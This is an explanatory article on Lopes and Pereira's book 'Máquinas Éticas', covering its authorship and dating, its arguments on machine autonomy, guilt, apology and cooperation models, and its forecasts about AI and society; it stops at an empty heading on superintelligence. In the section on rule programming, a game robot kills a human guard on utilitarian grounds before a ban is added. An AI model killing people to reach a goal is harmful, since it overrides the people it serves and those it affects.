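# "Máquinas Éticas": António Barata Lopes's machine ethics in Portuguese and how it was received

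## Who is António Barata Lopes, and how was the book written?

*Máquinas Éticas: Da Moral da Máquina à Maquinaria Moral* ("Ethical Machines: From the Morals of the Machine to Moral Machinery") is a book in Portuguese about whether machines can be moral and how people might make them so. António Barata Lopes, a secondary school philosophy teacher and novelist, wrote it with the computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira. NOVA.FCT Editorial, a Portuguese university press, published the book, and Springer published the English translation, *Machine Ethics: From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality*, in January 2020.

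Machine ethics is the study of how to give machines the ability to make moral decisions. It often overlaps with the ethics of how people use machines, but the two are different subjects. Pereira and Lopes give an example of each in *Machine Ethics*. A person who sends out a program that poses as a human being is at fault for misusing a machine, while whether a program could itself refuse an order to hurt somebody is a question for machine ethics. Their practical reason for taking up the second question is that computer programs increasingly act on their own, in groups that include people, and in situations where somebody must answer for the result. Pereira usually calls his own research in this area "computational morality" (*moral computacional*), which means expressing moral reasoning in programs and simulating how moral behaviour evolves.

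The subtitle joins two projects, giving machines morals and studying human morality as a kind of machinery. This machinery is the set of rules and devices that societies adopt so that their members can live together. The authors expect the second project to help with the first, because people have to understand a morality properly before they can program it.

### The teacher and the computer scientist

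Lopes has a first degree in philosophy from the Portuguese Catholic University and a master's from Universidade Nova de Lisboa, also in philosophy. When the English edition appeared, he was teaching at the Anselmo de Andrade school in Almada, across the Tagus from Lisbon, and coordinating its department of social and human sciences. His biography in the book mentions no training in computing.

His other books are mostly fiction. Biblioteca Nacional de Portugal's *Catálogo da BNP*, which gives his year of birth as 1964, lists three fairly short novels by him, all published by Parsifal in Lisbon: *Como se Fosse a Última Vez* ("As If It Were the Last Time", 2014), *O Vale da Tentação* ("The Valley of Temptation", 2016) and *Um Passo em Falso* ("A False Step", 2022). He also wrote *Animais que Ficaram para a História* (2019), about animals that went down in history, with Raquel Oliveira. None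 of these books is about machine ethics. No article, essay or interview on the subject by Lopes alone has been found in Portuguese, but some may exist, because António Lopes is a common name in Portugal and a short piece in a school or local publication would be easy to miss. *Máquinas Éticas* is therefore the only known source for his views on moral machines.

Pereira's public record is much longer. He is an emeritus professor of computer science at Universidade Nova de Lisboa, and in 1984 he became founding president of the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence (APPIA). He directed the research centre CENTRIA from 1993 to 2008, according to his e-cultura biography, and received Portugal's National Medal of Scientific Merit in 2019. His research covers logic programming (writing programs as facts and rules from which a computer draws conclusions) and evolutionary game theory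 (the mathematical study of how strategies spread or die out when successful ones are copied). He had already written a technical book with Ari Saptawijaya, *Programming Machine Ethics* (2016). Academia Europaea's *Luís Moniz Pereira* lists both that book and *Machine Ethics* among his recent monographs.

Lopes had already collaborated on Pereira's *A Máquina Iluminada: Cognição e Computação* ("The Enlightened Machine: Cognition and Computation"), which Fronteira do Caos published in 2016. Lopes's role is unclear. His biography mentions the collaboration without describing it, and two announcements from that year name only Pereira as author. One is *Luis Moniz Pereira's new book launch* (2016), from Pereira's laboratory, NOVA LINCS, and the other is APPIA's notice of a presentation at the Banco de Portugal that April.

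The earlier book's central thesis, according to the newspaper article *A realidade tem uma lógica computacional*, was that imagination, love, selfishness, altruism and freedom all have a computational logic, as does the universe itself. *Máquinas Éticas* starts from a very similar view. In their preface, Pereira and Lopes treat intelligence as the result of processing information, and they trace a line from genes to memes, meaning beliefs, rules and other units of culture that people copy from one another. On that view, the usual sharp divisions between humans and other animals, or between nature and culture, make little sense, and a moral machine seems less strange than it would to someone who thinks morality belongs to humans by definition.

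### From an archive to a conversation

The new book began with Pereira's existing work on computational morality, which was scattered across scientific articles, talks and interviews, most of them in English. Pereira gave Lopes his whole digital collection, which kept growing as they worked, and left him free to choose what to use and how to organize it. The structure and contents changed over three years of frequent conversation.

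The preface ends with a three-page list of the publications that served as the book's starting point. There are nearly forty, dated 2008 to 2019, almost all by Pereira and his co-authors. Only two have Portuguese titles, and none is by Lopes. The contents page gives some idea of how he used them. Chapter 15, on children, young people and identity in the digital world, has sections called "Cybernetics and Cyberculture" and "Symbiosis and Syncretism", and the list includes a 2017 article by Pereira called "Cyberculture, Symbiosis and Syncretism". Much of the list is about logic programming and simulation, and a general reader could not have approached it unaided.

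In the original plan, Lopes, as a philosopher and teacher, would ask the questions a reader might ask and supply their historical background. The answers would come from Pereira's publications and lectures, put into less technical language. Lopes's experience as a novelist would help him connect the questions and answers in a way that kept people reading.

That arrangement did not last. The authors write that the work took them "into other directions", and the preface ends up with a different division:

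| Part of the book | Whom the authors credit |
|---|---|
| The more technical contents | Pereira |
| The whole conceptualisation of AI | Pereira |
| The questions | Both |
| Reflections on the more philosophical and social issues | Both |
| Speculation about the future of AI and of human societies | Both |

So Lopes contributed to the answers, at least on philosophy and society, and Pereira contributed to the questions. According to the preface, the book would not exist without Pereira's technical material. In the acknowledgements, Lopes thanks Pereira for his trust and for "total freedom" in choosing and reworking the contents, and says he learned far more in those three years than the book shows.

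This is the authors' own account, signed by both, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it, but it is much too general to show who wrote a given page. Chapter 1 illustrates the difficulty. Pereira gave a lecture in the Algarve town of Loulé in February 2019. *On Morals for Machines and The Machinery of Morals* (Pereira, 2019), the booklet of that lecture, opens by placing its audience at a crossroads of AI, machine ethics and their social impacts. Chapter 1 uses the same crossroads, with the same three roads, and the booklet is the first item on the preface's reading list.

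Pereira's later essay *Da maquinaria da moral à moral da máquina* ("From the machinery of morality to the morality of the machine") overlaps with the chapter far more. It follows the chapter for many pages, often sentence by sentence, but under his name alone. He writes that he studied certain cognitive capacities and developed a game in which a robot saves a princess. In the book, the studies are described as "research" that Pereira led, and the game's developer is not named. Because the essay came after the English edition, it cannot prove who first drafted the shared sentences, but it does show that Pereira considered much of the chapter his to reuse.

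Chapter 1 has several pages on Greek myth, before it gets to computers, that look more like Lopes's work. They cover the golden servants that the god Hephaestus built, Pandora as an artificial woman sent to punish humankind, and the brothers Prometheus and Epimetheus, one of whom thinks before acting and the other afterwards. Pereira's essay has only a short paragraph on Greek automata. Helena Barbas, the literary scholar who revised the Portuguese manuscript, wrote in her foreword that Lopes's "philosophical metaphors" made Pereira's main thesis more accessible, and the myths would fit that description. But attributing these pages to Lopes is a guess, and Pereira was interested in the subject too, since his essay cites the same two books on Greek myth as the chapter.

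### Why a dialogue, and why in Portuguese

Except for the opening chapter, an introduction and synopsis in continuous prose, the book is a conversation between Pereira, whom the preface calls a "scientist/philosopher", and Lopes, the "philosopher/novelist". They composed the dialogue, as Plato did his, rather than transcribing their three years of talk. They chose the form partly to make the point that solving one problem opens others and that no topic in science is ever closed. They also chose it for the reader's sake, because questions and answers are livelier than a treatise and let people skip about according to their interests. They admit that this leads to some repetition.

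They were writing for curious people outside the field and didn't want to produce a comprehensive academic monograph. English was an obstacle for such readers in Portugal, on top of the technical language, so they wanted the work in Portuguese and in one volume. Barbas similarly complained, from her own teaching and research, that reliable and readable publications on AI and related subjects are hard to find, particularly in Portuguese, and go out of date very quickly.

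The authors divide the twenty chapters into four groups as possible routes through the book. The page counts are for the English edition.

| Chapters | Theme | Pages | A chapter from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Artificial intelligence and the autonomy of machines | 32 | "Intelligence: From Natural to Artificial" |
| 4–9 | Social impacts | 42 | "Being and Appearance, or the Omnipresence of Algorithms" |
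| 10–16 | Computational morality | 46 | "Cognitive Prerequisites: The Special Case of Counterfactual Reasoning" |
| 17–20 | The future of AI, power and the digital revolution | 34 | "Who Controls What?" |

The boundaries between the four groups of chapters are loose. Judging by its title, Chapter 17, "Employing AI for Better Understanding Our Morals", belongs with the chapters on morality, but the preface puts it with the speculation about the future. Chapter 15, on young people online, sits in the middle of the moral group. The contents list numbers the chapters from 1 to 20 without part headings, so the groups are best taken as reading advice. The authors describe the closing speculation as "not very optimistic".

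### Two editions and an uncertain date

Springer released the English edition as an e-book on 22 January 2020 and in hardback a day later, in a series on applied philosophy edited by Lorenzo Magnani of the University of Pavia. Cristina Chabert translated the text, Pereira revised the translation, and Sean Welsh checked that it read like native English. The acknowledgements do not mention Lopes in connection with the translation. No full text of the Portuguese edition could be found, so the sections below report the book's arguments from the English translation rather than from Lopes and Pereira's original wording.

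The Portuguese edition is harder to date. The manuscript must have been well advanced by the middle of 2019, because its two forewords are dated June and September of that year. Springer's copyright page lists the book as originally published by NOVA.FCT Editorial in 2020. It seems more likely that this was the date Springer expected, since otherwise the Portuguese edition would have to have come out in the first three weeks of January. APPIA's *Machine Ethics*, a notice that Springer was taking preorders, already called the English text a version of "our new book", which suggests that the two editions were being prepared at the same time.

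Pereira has consistently dated the book to 2020. His essay gives that year and calls the Portuguese book "recent". The collection containing the essay came out that November, according to NOVA LINCS's *From Machinery of Morality to Machine Morals* (2020). He again described the English and Portuguese versions together as a 2020 book in notices of two talks the following spring (Pereira, 2021, *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality*).

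Barbas, who worked on the manuscript, disagrees. Her publication list, *artigos*, puts the English edition under 2020 and the Portuguese one under 2021, with the ISBN 978-989-54493-4-7. The public presentation came later still, on 27 October 2021 at the university's rectorate, according to the invitation Pereira (2021) posted on 19 October, *Convite para a apresentação do livro "Máquinas Éticas"*.

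The dates are consistent if the Portuguese book has 2020 printed in it but reached readers in 2021, though only checking a printed copy would settle this. The authors wrote the book in Portuguese, but the translation may well have come out first.

Even the subtitle varies between sources. On Springer's copyright page it ends in *Maquinaria Moral*, "moral machinery". Pereira's essay and Barbas both have *Maquinaria da Moral*, "machinery of morality", which is closer to the English subtitle. The essay's footnote also leaves out the words *Máquinas Éticas*, so a search for the main title would miss it. Culturgest, a Lisbon arts centre, printed a text by Pereira alone called *Da moral da máquina à maquinaria moral*, which is also the subtitle Springer gives for the joint book. Anyone who finds those words in a bibliography can tell the two apart by checking whether Lopes is named.

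Searches found no library record or publisher's page for the Portuguese edition. The Biblioteca Nacional de Portugal does not list *Máquinas Éticas* under its heading for Lopes, although that heading includes joint works, such as the animal book, and is recent enough to include a novel from 2022. The library may still hold the book under Pereira's name or under a separate heading for "António Barata Lopes". The faculty whose press published the Portuguese text has a library page for Pereira and Lopes's *Machine Ethics*, but it gives the ISBN of the English hardback.

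## How does the book say a machine could be moral?

The book's subtitle suggests that moral rules are devices that help people live together. If so, people can study how each device works and try to rebuild it in a program. Pereira and Lopes ask which mental abilities a single agent needs to make a moral decision, and whether a program could have them. They also ask how habits such as keeping promises or apologising survive in a population whose members could gain by cheating. They emphasise populations because they think a person alone on an island would not need morality.

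*Máquinas Éticas* argues that people and machines need the same morality because they will have to live together and justify their decisions to each other.

### From intelligence to autonomy

The argument that a machine could decide for itself begins with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1936 described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape. Turing showed that one such machine, given the rules of any other, could imitate it. Pereira and Lopes draw from this the principle that a process does not depend on the material that carries it out. The same program can run on different hardware, and if thinking is largely the processing of symbols, it could run on something other than a brain. They present this as an assumption, which a reader who believes that thought needs living tissue will reject.

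Next they define an intelligent agent as one that perceives a changing environment and achieves goals in it. Animals do this in varying degrees. Certain crows in Japan, for instance, act on an expectation about the future when they put nuts on the road while the traffic light is red and wait for cars to crush them. An autonomous agent, they say, goes further by building several possible futures from its own model of the world, comparing them in the light of its memories and preferences, and acting on the result. Its behaviour therefore comes partly from within. They conclude that people can build autonomous machines because software can represent every part of this process.

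*Máquinas Éticas* also sets a higher standard, taken from Immanuel Kant. Someone who refrains from stealing only to save his soul is following a ready-made rule, much as a closed program does. An autonomous agent reasons from general principles and can choose between moral systems. The book expresses doubt that most people manage this very often. It argues that machines could become autonomous in this sense, but concedes in chapter 16 that they still act on principles and powers that humans have given them.

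### Does determinism leave anything to choose?

An ordinary program given the same input in the same state will do the same thing every time. Pereira and Lopes therefore need autonomy to be compatible with determinism, the view that only one future can follow from the present state of the world. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that our future is closed, although we do not know how, and that free will can still exist. They add that very simple parts, such as neurons that either fire or don't, produce all the complexity of the world, and that free will "probably" emerges from the interaction of such parts.

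This is the weakest step in the argument. Simple deterministic parts can produce complicated behaviour, but that doesn't make the behaviour free, as the weather shows. The authors also seem to contradict themselves. In chapter 4 they call it "relatively irrelevant" whether the option an agent chose was the only one it could have selected. In chapter 14 they write that morality would make no sense if each situation had only one possible answer, yet in a deterministic world each situation has only one possible outcome.

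The two statements are consistent if the options an agent considers are different from the outcomes that physics allows. A chess program may examine a thousand moves even though its code and the position can lead to only one of them. The comparison still matters, because the program would have played something else if another move had scored better. On this reading, the agent must consider several options when deliberating (chapter 14), even though only one will ever happen (chapter 4). The authors probably mean something like this, but they do not say so explicitly.

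The argument would not satisfy a philosopher who thinks that blame requires a real ability to do otherwise, though that objection applies to people as much as to machines. A further problem for machines is that somebody may have chosen their preferences. The authors point to genetic algorithms, which vary and recombine candidate solutions, discard the poor ones and copy the good ones, and so reach answers that no programmer wrote. But a programmer still chooses the test that decides which candidates survive. The argument makes a good case that a machine could deliberate, but a much weaker case that it could deserve blame.

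### Learning from what did not happen

Chapter 14 is about counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened had something been different. Pereira and Lopes give the example of a forest fire that lightning started after a long hot summer, when dry leaves covered the ground. The reasoner imagines the same lightning without the leaves and concludes that it would not have caused such a huge fire. The leaves therefore made a difference, and clearing them might prevent the next big fire.

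The authors use the same method to judge intentions. When an agent causes harm while pursuing a goal, they consider whether the agent would still have reached the goal without the harm. If not, the harm was indispensable and the agent may have intended it. Otherwise, the agent need not have intended it.

The trolley problem, a standard puzzle in ethics, illustrates the test, although the example is not the chapter's own. A bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one man. The five would have lived even if the man had jumped clear, so his death was not needed. If the bystander instead pushes a man in front of the trolley to stop it, the plan works only if the trolley hits him. The test shows what an agent needed, which may differ from what the agent wanted, so a bystander who had always hated the man on the side track would still pass.

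Counterfactuals can also help agents cooperate. In a game called the Stag Hunt, two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. Each gets 4 if both hunt stag, a hunter who goes after hare gets 3, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Suppose one hunts hare and the other hunts stag. A hare hunter who learns by imitation sees that the other got nothing and sticks to hare, but one who reasons counterfactually sees that hunting stag too would have brought 4, and switches to stag.

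According to Pereira and Lopes, experiments with artificial agents clearly favour counterfactual reasoning over imitation, and a small minority of agents who use it can lead a whole population to a better state. This improvement is not automatic, since the disappointed stag hunter in the single game above would switch to hare by the same reasoning. Pereira and Lopes also warn that selfish agents can use counterfactuals just as well.

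### Emotions, guilt and apology

A common objection to moral machines is that they have no hormones and therefore no emotions. Pereira and Lopes reply that what matters is the function emotions serve. Fear, for example, prepares an animal for what is coming. The neuroscientist António Damasio has proposed that emotional memories guide our quick decisions before we work out any reasons, and a program could store and use past experience in a similar way. Pereira and Lopes expect computers to have something that serves the function of fear without the computers being frightened.

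Their example is Gasparzinho ("Casper"), a robot that a team at Lisbon's Instituto Superior Técnico developed for children in a cancer ward. It can recognise emotions to some extent, and it helps stop the children from isolating themselves with their gadgets. The authors accept that recognising emotions does not make a machine moral.

Guilt is the emotion they most want machines to have. In the models Pereira and his colleagues built, guilt is a calculation. An agent that has betrayed a cooperative partner calculates that another move would have been better, deducts something from its own winnings and changes its behaviour. This puts the agent at a disadvantage at first, but moderate guilt in a few agents can spread cooperation through a population, as long as those agents do not feel guilty towards agents who feel no guilt. Guilt also has an advantage over shame because it does not depend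 on getting caught.

Pereira and Lopes conclude that machines "must feel guilt", but the models show only that a group can benefit from a rule that makes agents lower their own scores. They themselves describe this research in chapter 17 as leaving emotions out. A more serious objection comes from chapter 11, where they write that pretending to be brave is very different from being brave, even in its results. If the same is true of guilt, a machine that simulates it might not bring the benefits they expect. They could answer that an agent that actually gives up its winnings and changes its behavior has done everything cooperation requires.

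That answer works better for apologies. According to chapter 16, a sincere apology counts as one whether it comes from a person or a machine. The authors make sincerity something others can check by requiring the apologiser to accept some loss, which others can see, unlike remorse.

### Putting rules into a machine

The robot's rescue of the princess is the book's most concrete example of moral programming. Two bridges lead to her castle, one guarded by a giant spider and the other by a ninja. The robot begins as a utilitarian, choosing the action it expects to have the best result, and it kills the ninja because the spider is more dangerous. The princess refuses to be saved by something that kills humans. The robot then receives a rule against killing humans, which overrides its utilitarian reasoning, and tries again.

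Pereira and Lopes want this kind of combination because they distrust any single moral theory. They imagine a benefactor at a charity dinner who poses for a photograph while signing a cheque for €100,000. A utilitarian would approve because the money will keep a children's charity going, but a Kantian would object to the selfish motive. They also distrust opinion polls, because programming the most popular answer to each dilemma could perpetuate wrong decisions.

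For now, the book recommends starting with places that have clear norms, such as hospitals, libraries and nursing homes. Its own example shows that even these norms can soon fail to settle what a machine should do. A nursing-home robot may hand out stronger painkillers only with a doctor's approval, but a resident has a terrible headache and no doctor is answering. The book doesn't decide what the robot should do.

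Developers of language models also combine rules with broader principles. OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. It contains specific rules, some as firm as the princess's ban on killing, and general principles that leave room for judgement. Applying those principles is closer to what Pereira and Lopes call autonomy than to anything the robot does in their game. One advantage of the game is that the robot displays its reasoning in a thought balloon, where a programmer can see which rule overrode which. A language model learns its behaviour in training, so a written principle can guide it but can't guarantee what it will do.

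### How cooperation spreads

The population models, which are Pereira's side of the book, use evolutionary game theory. Each agent has a strategy, a rule for what to do in a given situation. The agents play a game with fixed payoffs, those who do badly tend to copy those who do well, and occasionally an agent changes strategy at random. The researchers look for strategies that, once common, can hold out against new ones.

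The usual game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Pereira and Lopes's version, two suspects get six years each if both stay silent and eight each if both confess. If only one confesses, he gets two years and the other gets ten. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

One way out is to recognise what the other player intends. In repeated games, agents with this ability beat well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and they raised the general level of cooperation even when they lost some payoff for using it. Players can also make an agreement beforehand. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) combines the two methods. Its agents first try to judge the partner's intention and propose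 an agreement only when they are unsure.

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) is the original study of agreements. Its players meet only once, so they cannot rely on reputation or revenge. A player may pay to arrange an agreement to cooperate, and anyone who accepts it and then defects owes the proposer compensation. The study compares five strategies.

| Strategy | Attitude to agreements | Play |
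|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Accepts | Always cooperates |
| Defector | Refuses | Always defects |
| Proposer | Proposes and pays for one | Cooperates if the partner accepts, otherwise does not play |
| Fake committer | Accepts | Defects anyway and owes compensation |
| Free-rider | Accepts but never proposes | Cooperates under an agreement, otherwise defects |

### How much compensation is enough?

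To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 4, and that arranging an agreement takes 1 point. When two proposers meet, each gains 3 from cooperating and arranges the agreement half the time, for an average of 2.5. A proposer who meets a fake committer loses 2 and receives the compensation. The fake committer gains 4 and pays the compensation. Two fake committers get nothing from each other. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, the average payoffs are as follows.

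| Compensation | Proposer | Fake committer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.75 | −0.50 |

Proposers gain the advantage once compensation exceeds 1.75. In general, the payoffs in the study imply that compensation must exceed the cost of cooperating plus three quarters of the cost of the agreement. Han and colleagues found that once compensation is high enough, raising it further doesn't change how common proposers are, because fake committers are already losing. Free-riders remain a threat because they keep their agreements and so never pay compensation.

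Pereira and Lopes report the same result, but they put the threshold for sufficient compensation at roughly the cost of the agreement plus the *benefit* of cooperation, which would be 5 in this example. Han and colleagues put it at roughly the cost of the agreement plus the *cost* of cooperation, which is 2. Because the benefit is always larger than the cost, the book's figure is sufficient but too high, and a contract based on it would set a needlessly severe penalty. This looks like a slip, and it weakens the book's own practical advice that contracts do not need extreme penalties for minor problems.

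The burden of arranging an agreement matters more than the penalty. Proposers can survive against free-riders only if that burden is less than two thirds of the net gain from cooperating, which is 2 in the example. Above that limit, the free-riders, who benefit from agreements without sharing the burden, take over. If proposers can insist on sharing it, the limit triples.

Han and colleagues also compared agreements with simply punishing defectors afterwards. When arranging either one reduced players' payoffs only slightly, punishment needed a much harsher penalty, about 14 in the model's units, to produce as much cooperation as agreements did. When arranging agreements reduced payoffs a lot, punishment worked better.

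This assumes that somebody can make cheats pay compensation. If cheats pay only half the time, the compensation has to be twice as high to have the same effect.

In longer relationships, players also make mistakes. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, studied repeated games in which agreements can break down by accident. Players tended to take revenge by defecting for the rest of the game. Apology and forgiveness could save the agreement even when mistakes were frequent, but only if the player apologizing gave up enough of their payoff. Pereira and Lopes add that apologies that sacrifice too little are worse than none, because cheats can keep betraying their partners and apologizing, and cooperation falls below the level that revenge alone would produce.

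When some people in a larger group will not commit to a shared project, the others can call it off or go ahead and restrict those people's access to the benefits. According to the book, restricting access usually works better when the group is large or the project is very valuable, even if enforcement takes considerable resources.

### The later article, and whether success makes a rule right

Besides the book, Lopes co-wrote a journal article on machine ethics, *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (Pereira, Han and Lopes, 2021), which reworks chapter 17 for *Entropy*. The article extends the summary to the regulation of powerful new AI technologies, with the aim of sharing their benefits fairly. It also ties moral autonomy more explicitly to counterfactual reasoning, as something that agents develop by learning from one another over many generations. It repeats the chapter's mistaken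 compensation threshold.

Pereira and colleagues also cite research that found that a preference for following one's own moral standards better explains several kinds of unselfish behaviour. This does not fit easily with models in which agents copy whatever behaviour brings the most benefit. Such models may explain how a standard became common, but they don't account for people who keep to it even when doing so leaves them worse off.

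The models also cannot show that a successful strategy is morally right. Pereira and Lopes describe a study in which agents who balanced selfishness and altruism came to refuse to cooperate with pure altruists, because the altruists were supporting free-riders. They contrast this result with the Christian teaching of turning the other cheek, which they call an unreasonable requirement. But a Christian could accept the study's results and still believe in turning the other cheek, because the teaching is not a prediction about which behaviour will spread.

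The book's objection to opinion polls applies here too. If a majority can be wrong about a dilemma, a population of agents can settle on a bad rule. The book warned that copying popular answers would perpetuate "wrong decisions". In the article, Pereira and colleagues changed this to "evolutionarily sub-optimal decisions", which is a different standard. A group whose members cooperate perfectly with each other could meet the new standard while treating outsiders cruelly.

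## What does the book say AI will do to society?

Pereira and Lopes expect AI to make a few owners richer and more powerful, and to leave most other people with less work and less control over their lives. They think governments can still prevent this by changing how society shares work and wealth. According to the preface, the book's social reflections come from both authors, so readers are more likely to find Lopes's own views in those reflections than in the chapters on game theory.

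### From automation to a caste society

The authors spread their main argument over several chapters and never set it out formally. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Machines are taking over mental work as well as physical work.
2. Most of the gains go to the people who own the machines.
3. Most other people lose their jobs or have to accept worse ones.
4. The present social contract, meaning the arrangement that links work to wages, taxes and pensions, does not give them a fair share of the gains.
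5. Without a new social contract, society will therefore divide into castes and eventually break apart.

In the "caste society" the authors describe, robot owners would be at the top, followed by the people who administer the machines, then executives, and finally "the exploited". Some readers might call this neo-feudal, because ownership would largely decide a person's place in it.

For the first step, the authors point to machines that play chess and make medical diagnoses. Doctors are already teaching programs to read X-rays, and so are training their own replacements. The authors also answer business leaders who promise that AI will free people from routine tasks to do creative ones. They reply that most people spend their working lives on routine tasks, such as driving a truck or interpreting scans. This is a good reply because someone whose whole job is routine has little to gain from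 that promise.

The evidence for the second step is weaker. The book says that the rich are getting richer and the poor poorer, and that powerful minorities have always exploited majorities, but it gives no figures. One example is Watson, an IBM system that won television quizzes. The book suggests Watson might give an advantage to any company that can afford a licence, but its footnote cites an article about how Watson overpromised and underdelivered in health care.

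The third step is the weakest. In chapter 1, Pereira and Lopes say that reports from several organisations point to 15–20% additional unemployment by 2030 because of AI alone. But one of these reports, by the McKinsey Global Institute, predicted, according to chapter 10, that 75 to 375 million people, or 3–14% of the world's workforce, would have to change profession by 2030 to keep a full-time job. People who change profession are not necessarily unemployed, and even 20% is far from most people. In a later article without Lopes, *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, Pereira repeats the higher figure and adds references, but does not show how he reached it.

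McKinsey also found that in 60% of occupations, machines could do at least 30% of the work. That figure alone can't be used to predict job losses, which also depend on sales. Suppose a firm with ten employees automates 30% of their work. Seven people can now produce what ten did before, so three may lose their jobs. But if lower prices increase sales by 43%, the firm needs all ten again.

A more modest version of the argument does not depend on mass unemployment. The book gives the example of an architect on an online platform who gets an email asking for two hours' work to check that a building design made by software is legal and sign it. The architect still has work, but much less of it and on worse terms. If the same happened in many professions, owners could gain a great deal while few people were officially unemployed.

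The prediction that a caste society would break apart is also uncertain. In chapter 1, the authors expect a revolt on the scale of the French Revolution. In chapter 8, they warn of "very robust technological dictatorships" and mention that China has more than 200 million surveillance cameras. A government with that much information about its citizens might be able to stop a revolt before it started, and the authors do not explain why they expect such a government to fail.

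### What would the new contract contain?

The best argument in *Máquinas Éticas* for sharing the gains from AI does not depend on any forecast. Families, schools and publicly funded research centres all helped to create AI, so the public has a claim on what it earns. The book rejects the idea that the owners simply deserve their wealth, because nobody can show merit without a society that educates and protects them. This justifies giving the public a share, but does not establish how large that share should be. Almost every other product also depends on schools and public institutions, and its makers already pay some tax.

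Pereira and Lopes make two main economic proposals:

- **Taxes on machines.** When a machine replaces a worker, it should pay the taxes and social security contributions that the worker paid, because today's pensions depend on them. They especially want to tax software, which spreads more easily than robots.
- **Shorter hours.** If a machine does part of someone's job, that person should work less for the same salary.

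The tax would be hard to calculate. A program that saves each of a hundred clerks one hour a day does the work of about twelve full-time clerks, but it does not replace any particular person. The authors do not suggest a rate or a way of counting.

### Memes and ready-made lives

The authors also think people's habits of mind make it harder to resist. They explain this partly with the theory of memes, a term coined by the biologist Richard Dawkins. In their examples, memes guide people in building a canoe and making friends. In chapter 8, they describe people as throwaway vehicles for genes, which are reproduced through sex, and memes, which are reproduced through education. Memes compete inside each brain to guide what a person does, since a person can only do one thing at a time.

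This view makes teachers look replaceable. Chapter 10 includes "teaching already very standardized memes" in a list of routine jobs, next to driving a truck and working on an assembly line. But the theory doesn't explain much, because the authors give no way of telling where one meme ends and another begins. It also fits badly with their hope that critical, well-informed citizens will keep AI under control, since it is hard to see how education that only copies memes could teach anyone to question them. They admit in chapter 7 that there is no recipe for teaching critical thinking.

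Chapter 6 of *Máquinas Éticas* says that "the vast majority do not live but fulfil pre-established algorithms." It draws on the Marxist philosopher György Lukács, who argued that capitalism makes it hard for people to see how their society works as a whole. In the book's account, specialists understand their own field and passively accept everything else, like single instructions in a program too large for them to see. Tiring work then leaves them with energy only for passive entertainment, which an industry designs for them.

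This may describe some people's lives well, but the authors offer no evidence that it describes the vast majority. Their use of "algorithm" is also confusing, because they say in the same chapter that all living things run algorithms, so running one cannot be what is wrong with these lives. Their real complaint seems to be that people have stopped imagining alternatives, which would make them less autonomous by the book's own definition.

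### Young people online

Chapter 15 is about children and teenagers, who are still forming their identities while phones, games and social networks take up much of their attention. The authors distinguish between symbiosis, in which individuals cooperate but remain distinct, and syncretism, in which they merge, as when a newborn does not yet distinguish itself from its mother. Their online examples of symbiosis are Wikipedia and shared software projects. They associate syncretism with constant new stimulation, superficiality and the copying of other people's identities, and think young people get too much of it.

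According to the book, young people dislike phone calls because they cannot control where a conversation will go or how long it will last, so they prefer two-line messages. Constant stimulation leaves them little time to organise what they learn and makes them less tolerant of waiting or uncertainty. Parents distracted by their own devices make their children feel more isolated.

Some of this may be true, but the evidence is weak. The authors rely mainly on psychoanalytic writers, the psychologist Sherry Turkle and a newspaper article. They do not compare young people who use their phones a lot with those who use them less, so they cannot tell whether phones make people lonely or lonely people use their phones more. They even list schizoid personality disorder, a psychiatric diagnosis, among the effects. Although Lopes is a schoolteacher, the chapter includes no evidence from his classroom.

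The authors accept that much research remains. They also wonder whether a separate identity is worth defending at all costs, since they believe Eastern cultures give priority to the family or community. If it isn't, some of what they call damage may only be change.

### Pandora and the Minotaur

The authors sometimes use myths to introduce ideas they later argue for, and sometimes use them in place of an argument. In chapter 1, the contrast between far-sighted Prometheus and impulsive Epimetheus prepares readers for later chapters on comparing possible futures. The authors also suggest that humanity is repeating Epimetheus's mistake of accepting Pandora and understanding the danger too late, but the myth cannot show that this is true of AI.

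In the book, Pandora carries out Zeus's revenge by tempting the curious Epimetheus to open a jar of catastrophes, so the danger comes from what her maker wants. In his later article, Pereira has Pandora open the jar herself, out of curiosity and without malice, and warns that curious machines could cause disasters despite good intentions. Both worries about AI are reasonable, but the myth can be adapted to fit either.

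*Máquinas Éticas* also uses the biblical story of Adam and Eve in different ways. In chapter 7, the story represents an old fear of knowledge, and the book responds that the problems knowledge creates need more knowledge. The dedication reverses the story and offers the forbidden fruit to machines, so that they can learn what it is to be human.

Chapter 20 adapts the myth of the Minotaur. The wife of King Minos of Crete fell in love with a bull, and the craftsman Daedalus built an artificial cow so that she could mate with the bull. She gave birth to the Minotaur, half man and half bull, which Minos shut in a labyrinth and fed with young Athenians. In Pereira and Lopes's modern version, countless small hybrids of human and machine are loose in the world, while humans wander in the labyrinth, distracted by shopping and needs that others have created for them.

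This myth puts the responsibility on people, since Minos caused the trouble by breaking his promise. The authors likewise say that algorithms act only on powers that groups of humans have given them, and readers can check this by asking who put a particular system in charge. But only the image supports the claim that consumers are "slaves to a system". In the myth, Theseus found his way out of the labyrinth by following a thread. The authors call for "a new paradigm" in Chapter 20 but admit that they do not know how it will come about.

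The same chapter says that machines could free everyone from work, as slaves freed some Athenians to do philosophy. The authors then ask whether it would be wrong to enslave a conscious machine, and suggest that people could program it to enjoy its position. Yet they pity human "slaves" who do not realise they are enslaved. If being content does not make slavery acceptable for a person, they need to explain why it would for a conscious machine.

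### Superintelligence and control

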